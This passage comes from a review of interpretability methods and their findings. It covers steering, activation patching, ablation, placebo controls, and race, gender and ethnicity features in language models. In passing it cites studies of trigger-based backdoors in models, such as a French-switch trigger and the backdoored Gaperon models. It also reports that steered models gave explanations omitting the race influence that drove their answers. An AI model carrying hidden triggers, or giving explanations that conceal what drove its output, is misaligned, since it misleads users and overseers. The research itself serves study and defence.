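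Steering often needs such large values, possibly because the next layer cancels part of the added vector. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families each layer tends to partly undo what the previous layer added. The cosine similarity between the contributions of neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2. A direction that the model uses could therefore have little effect at natural strength, so a failure at that strength doesn't rule it out. An effect that appears only at ten times natural strength is still weak evidence about ordinary runs. It is best to report the effect at a range of strengths and mark where the natural range ends.

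### Activation patching

Activation patching copies the new value from another run of the model instead of calculating it. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues introduced it in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), a study of gender bias. They borrowed the idea from medical statistics. A drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. In a language model, the input text corresponds to the drug and an internal component corresponds to the aspirin.

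Their measure of bias was the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype divided by the probability of the one that fits it. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent, a ratio of 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. The total effect of the change was

13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 93.

To find how much of this passes through a particular component, they kept the word "nurse" but gave the component the value it had in the run with "man":

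indirect effect = (ratio for "nurse" with the component's value from "man") / (ratio for "nurse") − 1.

The direct effect is the reverse, with "man" in the text and the component held at its value for "nurse".

They also patched attention heads, the separate units of an attention block, using sentences in which they swapped "she" for "he". In the smallest standard GPT-2, changing 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as changing all of them. As a control, they ran the same model with random weights. The total effect on sentences about professions was 0.12 with random weights and 112 in the trained model, so the bias comes from training, not the network's design.

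Later studies usually report a recovery percentage. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* measures the preference for French as a logit difference, LD. A logit is a token's score before the softmax, and LD is the average logit of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English ones. The procedure takes three runs. The clean run contains the trigger, the corrupt run has random noise in place of the trigger's embeddings, and the patched run is the corrupt run with one activation copied from the clean run. Then

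recovery = 100 × (LD_patched − LD_corrupt) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupt).

If LD is 6 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupt run and 1 in the patched run, patching the activation has recovered 50 per cent of the effect. The reverse experiment copies a corrupt activation into the clean run and measures how much of the effect disappears.

What the test reveals depends on how the two runs differ. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Copying activations from "The Louvre is in" shows where the model processes the landmark, while copying them from the same phrase in Italian shows where it represents the language. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer such pairs to random noise because weak noise may leave the answer unchanged and the pairs are better at holding everything else fixed. A pair such as "widow" and "widower" would isolate gender in the same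 way.

Researchers can also patch along a single direction by setting t in the formula for h′ above to the score in the other run.

### Placebos and other checks

Almost any disturbance changes a model's output a little, so researchers repeat the intervention with a control direction, making a change of the same size. The usual control is a random direction, but in a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to most of the directions the model uses, so a candidate direction can easily have a larger effect. A stricter control is a direction found by applying the same method to texts that don't differ in the category, such as two sets of names from the same racial group. If removing that direction reduces bias just as much, the original direction's effect isn't specific to race.

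Two changes to a model can be matched in size in different ways, and the choice can affect a test's result. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, patched a fixed group of grammar features in a Llama model, using two ways of calculating how active the features were, and checked whether each version switched the answer between "is" and "are". When they gave the two changes the same overall length, the results differed on 12 of 304 inputs. When they scaled the changes to shift the model's output probabilities by the same amount, the results agreed on every input. In a much smaller test with "himself" and "herself", matching the lengths separately at each token gave the closest agreement. Researchers who report a placebo result should therefore state what they held equal.

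SAE ablations also need to be compared with the model running on the full reconstruction, because the rebuilt activation is never perfect. Suppose a trigger works 98 per cent of the time in the unaltered model, 30 per cent with the full reconstruction, and 5 per cent after a feature is ablated. Most of the 93-point drop then comes from the SAE's errors, and the feature accounts for at most 25 points. Antoun and colleagues therefore measure the drop from the full reconstruction, and they report it only if the trigger still works at least half the time with that reconstruction.

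Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, turn this into a score:

sufficiency = (average LD with the reconstruction) / (average LD without intervention).

They also test whether the SAE's error, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, contains information that the task needs. They replace the activation with its average over all the texts plus this error, and compare the result with mean ablation, which uses the average alone. If the model still does the task well with the error added, the error contains information that the task needs, and ablating the SAE's features cannot remove it.

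A behaviour can also disappear because the intervention has damaged the model. In the French backdoor, corrupting the activation at the last token of the trigger stops the switch completely but also harms the model's other abilities. Such damage could mislead a study of bias that uses Vig and colleagues' ratio, in which 1 means no bias. A damaged model that gives "he" and "she" a probability of 0.001 per cent each also has a ratio of 1. Researchers should report the two probabilities separately and check that the model still predicts ordinary text about as well as before.

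Finally, an intervention can keep each number in an activation within its natural range and still produce an unnatural activation. Suppose natural activations fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. Grant and colleagues found shifts away from natural activations with patching along a difference of means, SAE reconstructions, and directions optimised for their effect. They stress that such shifts are harmless if later layers ignore them. The danger is that the shifts activate a pathway that the model doesn't use on real text.

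### Right answer, wrong route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen with a network of three hidden units. For an input *x*, the units have the values (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is

0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third = *x*.

Only the third unit affects the output. The first varies with the input but can't influence the output, and the second would if it were ever nonzero, but it is always zero.

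Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction (1/√2, 1/√2, 0) leaves the third unit alone and changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 0 + 4 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. The first unit differs between the two inputs, and the patch transfers part of that difference to the second unit, which changes the output. The result is perfect by the usual standards, even though the network never computes its answer this way.

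A similar case occurs in GPT-2 Small, on sentences such as "Mary and John met, and John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Distributed alignment search (DAS) adjusts a direction until patching along it produces the desired output. Patching along a direction that DAS found in one feed-forward block removed 46.7 per cent of the logit difference between the two names. The figure fell to 13.5 per cent once the part of the direction that cannot affect the block's output was removed. Copying the block's entire activation slightly strengthened the correct answer. A direction in the residual stream lost much less of its effect, which was 141 per cent before the same check and 128 per cent after it. An effect above 100 per cent means that the model came to prefer the wrong name on average.

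In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard such cases as facts about the geometry of activations. They point out that the feed-forward direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, and they consider this a failure to find anything. They also criticise a second experiment, on factual recall, for fitting each direction to a single pair of facts.

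Wu and colleagues mainly argue that the check also rejects good directions. In the three-unit network, the right direction is obviously the third unit, (0, 0, 1). Removing the part that cannot affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and they calculate that patching along this vector gives 1.8 instead of 5, a loss of 80 per cent of the effect. They get 1.8 only because they leave the vector at its reduced length. The patching formula requires a vector of length one, and rescaling to that length brings the output back to 5. However, the misleading direction also gives 5 after rescaling, because only one direction in this network affects the output. So Wu and colleagues are right that the check can't separate good directions from bad ones here, but not for the reason they give.

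Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, made the question testable by planting hidden pathways in four language models of up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so they did not change the models' answers, but an intervention could activate them. One task was to choose "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". When DAS searched for a gender direction, 81 to 100 per cent of its successes ran mainly through a planted pathway, for the three kinds of pathway that were easiest to detect. Measuring how far the new activations were from natural ones did not help identify these cases. On the gender task, successes that depended on a planted pathway usually produced activations closer to natural ones than genuine successes did.

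That shows what can happen in a model with such pathways, but not how common the pathways are. To estimate this, Liu and Chen took unmodified models and forced the later neurons to stay within the ranges they have in natural runs with the same answer. This would undo much of any success that depended on unusual activity. At most 0.8 per cent of successes with standard methods showed strong dependence of this kind. However, the check missed nearly all cases in the modified models where every neuron stayed within its natural range and only the combination was unusual. It caught at most 2.6 per cent of these, compared with 80 to 94 per cent of the easily detected cases.

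A difference-of-means direction is less likely than one from DAS to activate a pathway the model doesn't normally use, because it isn't optimised to change the output. It can still do so by accident, especially at high steering strengths.

### What success and failure show

Researchers can test a candidate direction by ablation and by steering, and passing one test does not imply passing the other. Ablation removes the direction and leaves everything else in place. If the behaviour disappears, the direction was necessary for it on those texts. Steering adds the direction to texts where the category or trigger is absent. If the behaviour appears, the direction was sufficient to produce it, given everything else in those texts.

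Suppose a model writes "she" only when one direction marks the person as female and another marks that person as the subject of the sentence. Ablating either direction stops the model from writing "she", but adding just one of them where both are absent achieves nothing. Now suppose instead that either a female first name or the word "mother" is enough, and that each has its own direction. Adding either direction produces "she", but when a text contains both cues, ablating one direction changes nothing. The four possible outcomes therefore support different conclusions:

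| Ablation suppresses the behaviour | Steering induces it | What this supports |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model uses the direction on these texts, and adding it is enough to produce the behaviour. |
| Yes | No | The model needs the direction together with something else, or the steering was too weak. |
| No | Yes | The direction can produce the behaviour, but ordinary runs may use another pathway. |
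| No | No | There is no evidence of use, and the direction may be only a detector, like many features in the backdoored Gaperon models. |

These conclusions assume that the placebo did not produce the same effect and that the model still works normally. They also apply only to the kinds of text in the experiment. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a pattern of results should support an account of how a model computes something before it is accepted, including an effect that carries over to new examples.

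An ablation that has little effect is especially hard to interpret because models can compensate for damage. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer, another layer made up for part of the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation in that study at about 70 per cent. At that rate, ablating a component that normally raises the logit for "she" by 2 might lower the logit by only 0.6. A researcher who compared that drop with a noisy placebo could easily conclude that the component does nothing.

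One remedy is to ablate the candidate direction and its likely backups together. If removing either of two directions alone has little effect but removing both stops the behaviour, the model probably has two ways of producing it. This is practical for a few candidates, but 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs, and a backup may involve more than one feature.

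## What do features for race, ethnicity and gender respond to, and what do they change?

Ahsan and Wallace ran several of these tests on race features in two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. In each model, the feature that best predicted race was active on mentions of Black patients, but also on mentions of cocaine and prison. Steering with this feature made each model far more likely to call a patient potentially belligerent, but ablating it in realistic cases had almost no effect. Studies of ethnicity and gender have found similar mixtures, so a name like "the race feature" can mislead readers about both what a feature responds to and what it changes.

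### A race feature in hospital notes

In both models, a feature for African-American identity ranked first among features that predict whether a patient is Black or white. Used alone, it predicted race with an AUROC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one.

Only 4.3 per cent of the notes mention race, but this does not show that the feature picks up much more than explicit mentions, because doctors may mention race more often for Black patients. If they mentioned it equally often for both groups, a feature that responded only to "Black" and "African-American" would score about 0.52, counting ties as half. If a quarter of the Black patients' notes stated their race and none of the white patients' notes did, it would score 0.625.

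The passages that activate the feature most are better evidence. Besides "Black" and "African-American", they mention preterm labour and gestational hypertension (high blood pressure in pregnancy), which are more common among Black patients. They also mention cocaine use, incarceration, gunshot wounds and an altercation with the police. Ahsan and Wallace found a feature with the same pattern in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, so the pattern is not unique to Gemma.

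Some other highly ranked features have no obvious connection with race. In the larger model, one responds to descriptions of patients as "interactive" and another to family relationships. All the notes come from a single hospital, so these features may reflect how its staff wrote about different patients.

Ahsan and Wallace also had to relabel the features. The website Neuronpedia catalogues features with labels that language models write from general text, and these can be badly wrong for hospital notes. For each feature, Ahsan and Wallace gave a Llama model ten clinical passages that activated it strongly and ten that did not, and asked for a new description. They then checked how well the description picked out other passages that activate the feature. One feature's public label was about highway development, but its new label was about blood flow and dialysis, because the feature is active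 on words such as "bypass".

The new labels suit hospital text better, but they aren't necessarily more accurate. For example, the feature for vehicle repairs is also active on heart valve replacements, so it may represent replacing worn parts in general, which neither label captures.

### Steering towards a Black or white patient

To see whether the race feature affects the output, Ahsan and Wallace gave the models 500 summaries of hospital stays and asked whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. They increased the feature's activity *f* by a multiple of *f*_max, the highest activity of any feature on that input:

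f′ = f + α f_max.

The models also had to state the patient's race, which shows whether the steering had worked.

| Model | Steered towards | Change in share of "Yes" answers | Outputs that state this race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | Black | +51 points | 100% |
| 2 billion | White | −1 point | 80% |
| 9 billion | Black | +80 points | 78% |
| 9 billion | White | +9 points | 100% |

In one case, the smaller model at first answered "No" and added that the note did not mention race. After steering, it gave the patient's race as African American and answered "Yes".

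The effects of 51 and 80 points are very large, but Ahsan and Wallace chose the steering strength, α, partly to produce many "Yes" answers. They tried a range of values on 100 other summaries and divided the share of "Yes" answers by the text's perplexity, which rises when text becomes garbled. The effects are therefore closer to the most that the feature can do than to its typical influence.

The white features are also an imperfect control. In the middle layers, every candidate feature was active on any use of "white", including "white blood cell", so Ahsan and Wallace took their white features from later layers. Steering in later layers can still change the race that the model states, but it leaves fewer layers in which the change could affect the model's judgement of the patient.

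A more serious problem is that steering adds everything the direction represents. Ahsan and Wallace describe their experiment as changing only the patient's race, but their feature is also active on mentions of gunshot wounds and prison. Steering with it may therefore raise predicted belligerence by making the patient seem violent, whatever their race. One way to check would be to write "African-American" into the same summaries and see whether the answers change as much.

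Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, made a similar comparison using a different model, OLMo-7B-Instruct, and a different judgement, the risk of depression. They patched in an activation from "The patient is Black" or "The patient is White". The Black version led the model to rate 8.25 percentage points more patients as at risk, while stating the race in the text made a difference of 4.3 points. For women compared with men, the difference was 3.5 points with patching and 3.6 with text. The patching result for race varied a lot between prompts, so the gap between the two methods may be noise. Still, it is a reason not to treat the effect of an intervention as the effect of the patient's race.

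Ahsan and Wallace searched the steered models' written explanations for words such as "African", "Black" and "racial" and found none. The explanation in the example above cited stress, anxiety and medication for a mental health condition, although the model had just stated the patient's race. A doctor who relied on that explanation would have missed the influence of race. However, this influence came from artificially changing the activations, and explanations might be more reliable when a model takes the race from the text.

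### Ablation in invented and realistic cases

A feature causally affects a behaviour if ablating it suppresses the behaviour or steering with it induces the behaviour. By this standard, the race feature affects the patient stories that the models invent. Ahsan and Wallace asked the models for 500 short case descriptions for each of three medical conditions that strongly activate the feature, and counted how many of the patients were Black. They compared ablating the feature with adding an instruction to avoid demographics that reflect only stereotypes or stigma.

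| Condition | Model | No intervention | Instruction | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History of cocaine abuse | 2 billion | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension | 2 billion | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9 billion | 99% | 84% | 73% |

On average, ablation lowered the share of Black patients by 34 percentage points, and the instruction lowered it by 18. Some of the drop from ablation could come from the SAE's reconstruction errors, because the comparison model ran without the reconstruction.

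The realistic tasks gave a very different result. In three of them, the model had to judge from a real patient's hospital summary whether the patient was at risk of one of the same conditions. The other used medical scenarios in which every patient should receive pain medication. Ahsan and Wallace made two versions of each case, one stating that the patient was Black and one that the patient was white. They measured the model's preference for "Yes" as the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No", and the racial gap as

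gap = preference for the Black patient − preference for the white patient.

They then ablated seven race features in the smaller model and nine in the larger one, and calculated how much the overall preference shrank.

| Task | Model | Racial gap before ablation | Reduction in overall preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2 billion | 0.15 | 0.8% |
| Gestational hypertension | 2 billion | 0.18 | 1.1% |
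| Pain medication | 2 billion | 0.17 | 0.01% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9 billion | 0.51 | 2.9% |
| Pain medication | 9 billion | −0.20 | 0.3% |

A gap of 0.51 multiplies the odds of "Yes" against "No" by e^0.51, or about 1.67. On pain medication, the smaller model favoured Black patients and the larger one white patients.

The percentages in the last column are relative to the whole preference for "Yes" or "No", and the racial gap may be only a small part of that preference. An ablation that reduced the preference by 3 per cent could in principle close the gap completely. But the ablations here reduced the gap by only 0.05 for fibroids (about a tenth of its original size) and 0.03 for gestational hypertension (about a sixth), and did not change it in the other three tasks. An instruction not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of the five tasks, although in the cocaine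 task it overcorrected and made the model more likely to say "Yes" for white patients.

Ahsan and Wallace suggest that ablation worked on invented patients but failed on real notes because race may be fairly localised in simple tasks but spread out, or entangled with clinical concepts, in complex ones. Some independent evidence also suggests that race is spread out. In OLMo, Ahsan and colleagues patched a male activation into one layer at one token, scaled up by at least a factor of two. Every invented patient with multiple sclerosis or sarcoidosis became a man, although at least 94 per cent had been women before. Patching a single layer had a weaker effect on race, and patching several neighbouring layers together worked better. These patients were also invented, so race can't be spread out only in complex tasks.

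The spread of race information across layers is not enough to explain the failure either. When Ahsan and Wallace ablated race features in five successive layers, the largest reduction in preference rose only from 2.9 to 3.0 per cent. The relevant information may be in features whose labels do not mention race. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) found that the features contributing most to name-based bias were active on formal, academic and technical language. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) searched mortgage applications and found no race features, even though steering by race changed the decisions.

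Another, simpler explanation is that the two kinds of task require different outputs. When the model invents a case description, it has to state the patient's race, and the steering results show that the feature promotes words such as "African American". In the realistic tasks, the race is already in the text and the model answers only "Yes" or "No". Ablation could therefore make the model less likely to write "Black" without affecting what it infers from that word. A researcher could test this by also asking the model to state the patient's race in the realistic tasks. If ablation stopped the model from stating the race but left the gap in place, the bias would have to depend on something other than the ablated features.

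### Neurons for ethnic groups

Hu and colleagues looked for race and ethnicity in the models' neurons, without an SAE, and also found a mixture. Their first dataset, ToxiGen, contains machine-generated toxic statements about minority groups. Probes identified whether the target was Asian, Black, Latino or Native American with about 75 per cent accuracy in Qwen2.5 and Mistral and 78 per cent in Llama 3.1. These statements often name their target, so a classifier that only counted words might do at least as well.

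The logit lens mapped most of the probes' directions to sensible words, such as "Asian" or "indigenous", but it mapped Qwen's direction for Black people to fragments of computer code and the Chinese words for "steps" and "pelican". A direction can evidently help separate groups of texts even when the logit lens doesn't map it to the group's name.

The neurons closest to these directions promote many kinds of words. In Llama, one neuron for Black identity promotes "Jamaica", "Louisiana", "Harlem" and "Jazz", along with an offensive term for Black people. In Qwen, one promotes "racism" and "segregation". A Llama neuron that Hu and colleagues assigned to Native Americans promotes "colonial" and "colonies", but also "Colonel" and "Colin", so it may be related more to spelling than to colonial history. One of Qwen's neurons for the same group promotes "natural" as well as "indigenous".

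These lists show what a neuron promotes, which may differ from what activates it. When Hu and colleagues measured activity on ToxiGen, the Latino neurons responded well to statements about Latinos, averaging 0.83 in Llama and 0.71 in Qwen. The Asian and Native American neurons were often only weakly active on statements about their own group, and in some models their average activity was negative.

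The second dataset, C-REACT, supplied the clinical sentences that mention race directly or indirectly. Probes were right for 90 to 94 per cent of direct mentions and 76 to 82 per cent of indirect ones. The difference is smaller on a measure that gives each group equal weight. On that measure, Qwen scored 0.79 on both kinds, and Mistral did slightly better on the indirect ones.

Hu and colleagues then asked the models to infer from the indirect cues whether each patient was white, Black or Asian. Llama classified 395 of 537 white patients as Asian. Qwen made the same mistake 27 times. Mistral's most common error was classifying white patients as Black, with 16 cases. Llama's errors may be partly due to it placing Russia in Asia, since Russian was a common language among the white patients.

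Hu and colleagues noticed that Qwen's Asian neurons were highly active when it made these errors, but those neurons were highly active for everyone. Among patients whom Qwen classified correctly, their average activity was higher for white patients (6.04) than for Asian patients (3.86), so they were poor detectors of Asian patients. They may be responding to the word "Asian" in the prompt, which lists it as an option for every patient.

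Hu and colleagues tested whether the neurons affect the answer by forcing their activity to be negative in the cases that the models had misclassified. They multiplied positive values by −5 and negative values by 5, so that each neuron worked against the words it normally promotes. Doing this to the neurons from direct mentions eliminated the original wrong answer in all three models and raised the share of correct answers to 100 per cent in Qwen, 75 per cent in Mistral and about 80 per cent in Llama. Doing it to the neurons from indirect mentions corrected fewer cases and left some of the original errors in place.

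Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to compensation. They argue that many parts of a network can support an indirect cue, whereas the direct neurons are closely tied to the racial label in the answer. That close tie also makes the corrections less impressive. If an intervention in the last few layers suppresses the word "Asian", the model has to choose between "White" and "Black", and "White" is correct for every white patient it had called Asian. The test does not show how the same intervention changes the model's answers for Asian patients it had classified correctly.

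Llama's results are especially hard to interpret as removing a cause of its errors. During those errors, the direct Asian neurons had an average activity of −0.59, so on average they were already pushing the model away from the answer "Asian". Multiplying their activity by 5 pushes it further away, but doesn't show that these neurons caused the errors. A stronger intervention also damaged the models. With a factor of 20, Qwen gave no valid answer in 63 per cent of cases. Some of the invalid answers in the study were "Russian", which was not one of the options.

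### Gender neurons and features about gender bias

In an early and well-known example for gender, Templeton and colleagues trained an SAE with about 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in March 2024. One feature was active on discussions of gender gaps in professions, such as a remark that female nurses greatly outnumber male ones. The researchers set this feature to a high value and asked the model to complete "I asked the nurse a question, and". The model favoured female pronouns and went on to discuss how women have historically dominated nursing.

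This feature is active when text discusses gender bias, which is different from both gender itself and biased behaviour. It could be active while a model writes a careful essay on discrimination. Templeton and colleagues listed related features for attitudes to working mothers, for whether women should hold power, and for racist claims about crime. They generally had to set features outside their observed range to get interesting results, so the nurse example is weak evidence about what the model does in ordinary use. For gender bias, a steering vector made from one or two examples with and without the concept worked about as well as the SAE feature, but this was true of only two of the seven features they compared.

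Yu and Ananiadou (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing*, studied ordinary runs of an older model, Llama-7B. After "The nurse is a", the model ranked "woman" 15th among possible next tokens and "man" 109th. After "The guard is a", it ranked "man" 4th and "woman" 189th. Four neurons that contribute to these predictions behaved as follows:

| Neuron | Words it promotes when positive | Activity after "The nurse is a" | Activity after "The guard is a" |
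|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 11, feed-forward | herself, woman, actress | 0.15 | −0.04 |
| Layer 14, feed-forward | himself, male, boy | −0.06 | 0.18 |
| Layer 18, attention | himself, gentleman, Mr | −0.41 | 0.38 |
| Layer 20, feed-forward | herself, mother, woman | 1.09 | −0.03 |

When a neuron's activity is negative, it suppresses these words and promotes words for the other gender. All four neurons therefore push towards the stereotype in both sentences. The same neuron can promote "woman" after one occupation and "man" after another, so it acts more like a scale from one gender to the other than a detector of women.

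The search also found neurons that contribute to the gendered predictions but are not about gender. Two neurons in layer 2 respond to the marker at the start of every text. When Yu and Ananiadou masked just those two, the model's accuracy fell from 63.5 to 31.5 per cent on reading comprehension and from 51.9 to 7.5 per cent on arithmetic. It answered "3+5=" with 1. Researchers who measured only gender bias could easily mistake such neurons for an important part of that bias.

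Yu and Ananiadou therefore excluded neurons that mattered mainly at the start marker, and tested the rest for their effects on both bias and arithmetic. Editing the 50 neurons they selected left the model's other abilities almost unchanged but reduced bias only modestly. The score on StereoSet, a test of stereotypes on which an unbiased and competent model would get 100, rose from 58.5 to 61.6. On a second test, WinoGender, the difference between sentences about men and women fell from 0.95 to 0.81. Editing 50 neurons chosen in another way raised the StereoSet score to 70.4 but reduced accuracy on arithmetic to 2 per cent. Bias in this model seems to depend on many more neurons than the few obviously connected to gender, including some that the model needs for other tasks.

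"Nurse" and "guard" differ in much besides their gender stereotypes, so it is unclear what activates the four neurons in the table. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis* (2024), used two prompts that differ by only one word. One neuron that promotes names of professions had an activity of 3.39 after "A woman works as a" and 0.14 after "A man works as a", so the difference must come from "woman" and "man". These prompts don't show whether the neuron would respond in the same way to "My aunt works as a".

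### A category, a word or a bundle of correlates?

A feature that someone has labelled "Black" could stand for the category, for the word, or for a bundle of things that go with the category in the training text. All three would make it active on a typical sentence about a Black patient. To tell them apart, a researcher needs sentences in which they come apart:

| Text | Category | Word "black" | Bundle of correlates |
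|---|---|---|---|
| A Black man with pneumonia | active | active | active |
| An African-American man with pneumonia | active | inactive | active |
| A man in a black coat | inactive | active | inactive |
| A white man with a history of cocaine use | inactive | inactive | active |

Ahsan and Wallace's main features are active on both "Black" and "African-American", so they respond to more than a particular word. The middle-layer features for "white" are active on "white blood cell", so they look much more like detectors of the word itself.

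The feature's activity on "cocaine" suggests that it represents race together with things associated with it, but the last row of the table matters most. The feature might be active at "cocaine" only because the note called the patient African-American a few lines before. Equal activity at "cocaine" in notes about white patients would rule out that explanation. The invented case descriptions already provide some evidence against it, because their prompts named a condition and no race, yet ablating the feature still made Black patients less common. This suggests that the feature helps the model go from a mention of cocaine to describing a Black patient.

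A model can have several features related to race or ethnicity, so a clear result for one would not cover the others. In the smaller Gemma 2 model, Neuronpedia labels a feature in the first layer as African American identity or culture, and one in a middle layer as African American history. A feature in GPT-2 Small promotes the words "ethnicity", "nationality" and "gender", so it seems to relate to demographic categories in general rather than to any particular group.

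For gender, there is better evidence that models represent something more general than a word. Ahsan and colleagues took an activation from OLMo at the word "prostate" in a prompt about prostate cancer that did not state the patient's gender. They multiplied it by five and patched it into 26 sentences about professions such as nurse and secretary, which the model had continued with female pronouns. The pronoun became male in 25 of them, and in the last one when they multiplied the activation by seven instead. The activation from a medical text had the same effect as explicitly stating that someone is male. The scaling is a reason for caution, and a full test would also check that the patch doesn't introduce illness into the sentences.

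In *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026) used a stricter contrast for gender, age and four other categories, not including race. They kept the situation and the people in it fixed and changed only the answer. For example, the person who struggles with a phone app is either the grandfather, which fits the stereotype, or the grandson. They then chose the features whose activity differed most between the two answers. Of 139 such features in a Llama model that had public labels, 123 matched the category being tested. The gender features fell into groups for pronouns, nouns such as "women", and family roles. Since "grandfather" and "grandson" are different words, the contrast can't show whether these features respond to anything beyond the words themselves.

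Of the 535 features ablated in Llama, 98 had similar effects across languages. This is some evidence that those features respond to more than a single English word, since a feature tied to one word would be unlikely to affect Spanish and Dutch in the same way. The ablations were expected to reduce bias, and about 62 per cent did so on a separate test of stereotypes, but many of the rest increased it. For disability, ablating the selected features made Llama more biased on average and a Gemma model less biased. A label that correctly identifies a feature's category may therefore not predict whether removing the feature will reduce or increase bias.

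## Do models infer a person's category from names and indirect cues?

The clinical race feature could respond to explicit mentions of race, but chatbot users seldom state their race, age or gender. Their names, slang and hobbies can still suggest these things. Information from such cues reaches the activations that a model uses to produce its answer, and researchers have changed loan decisions and film recommendations by altering those activations. But it is much harder to show that the model has inferred the person's category. A conversation about playground games could lead a model to recommend children's films because both are about childhood, even if the model hasn't estimated the user's age.

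### Reading a user's attributes from a conversation

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early study. Chen and colleagues trained probes on the activations of LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chatbot from Meta, to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a conversation. The probes were 94 to 98 per cent accurate. Chen and colleagues took this as evidence that the chatbot has a "user model", and built a dashboard that shows users the probes' predictions. In a study with 19 people, the predictions were right 78 per cent of the time after six turns, and were more accurate for men than for women.

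The higher scores came from role-played conversations in which imaginary users had been assigned these attributes in advance. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) tested how much of the accuracy the wording alone could explain. A classifier that only counted short sequences in the text, without using the model's activations, was right 92 to 98 per cent of the time. All the probes that Chen and colleagues used to read attributes scored within the classifier's margin of error.

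Garg calls the score of such a text-only classifier the floor, and the best score that anyone could reach from the full input the ceiling. A probe's result is then

share of headroom = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Suppose a gender probe scores 0.96, with a floor of 0.95 and a ceiling of 1. The probe has covered a fifth of the headroom between floor and ceiling, but that headroom is only 0.05, so a small error in the floor would greatly change the fraction. Garg contrasts this with probes for whether a statement is true, which other researchers trained on comparisons of numbers and tested on Spanish–English translations. The floor there was 0.49, no better than guessing, and the probes reached 0.97, covering 94 per cent of the headroom.

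The role-played users' writing revealed their attributes, so the probe scores don't show whether the chatbot represents those attributes. The text classifier's baseline score fell to between 76 and 90 per cent when Garg trained it on conversations from one model and tested it on conversations from another. A probe would have more room to outperform the classifier in that test.

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, found that probes trained on planted cues may not work on less artificial text. They put a sentence suggesting one of 13 attributes, such as gender, continent, income or education, before an unrelated task, and trained probes to recover the attribute. In three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the probes had an average F1 score of 0.98 to 0.99 on new examples of the same kind, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on a collection of about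 27,000 real chats and 31,000 adversarial prompts. Probes trained on that collection scored 0.70 to 0.72 on it.

Part of the drop may come from the labels. The planted examples were labelled with whatever the researchers had inserted, while the collection was labelled with the model's own answers to multiple-choice questions about the user, and the model could be wrong or lack evidence. Still, a direction for "female" that comes from sentences such as "I am a woman" may be a poor guide to what happens when a woman asks for help with her tax return. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* found that, even among indirect cues, different cues for the same group change a model's behaviour in different ways. It attributes this to differences in how strongly the cues suggest the group and in what else they add to the text.

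Researchers can also set a task that forces the model to state its guess about a person's category. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), a user mentions lifting heavy weights at the gym and asks for the summary box of an imaginary Wikipedia article about them. The model has to fill in a gender, and the researchers can trace which neurons contribute to that word. They left a fuller study for later.

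### Equal approval rates and different activations

Names are a cleaner test than conversations because a researcher can change only the name. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, a preliminary draft by Jagdish Tripathy and Marcus Buckmann of the Bank of England, does this with 1,500 pairs of artificial mortgage applications to American lenders. Both applications in a pair gave the same credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county, but one had a name typical of Black Americans and the other a name typical of white Americans. There were 15 names of each kind. Gemma 3, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters, had to answer "A" to approve or "B" to deny.

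The model approved 27.27 per cent of the applications with white names and 27.13 per cent of those with Black names, a difference of two applications. Changing the name changed the decision in 22 pairs, of which 12 favoured the white name and 10 the Black one. Because so few decisions changed, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap is narrow, from about −0.5 to 0.7 percentage points. This is good evidence that the model treats the two sets of names alike on these forms. It is weaker evidence about longer applications with references or personal statements, which leave more room for judgement.

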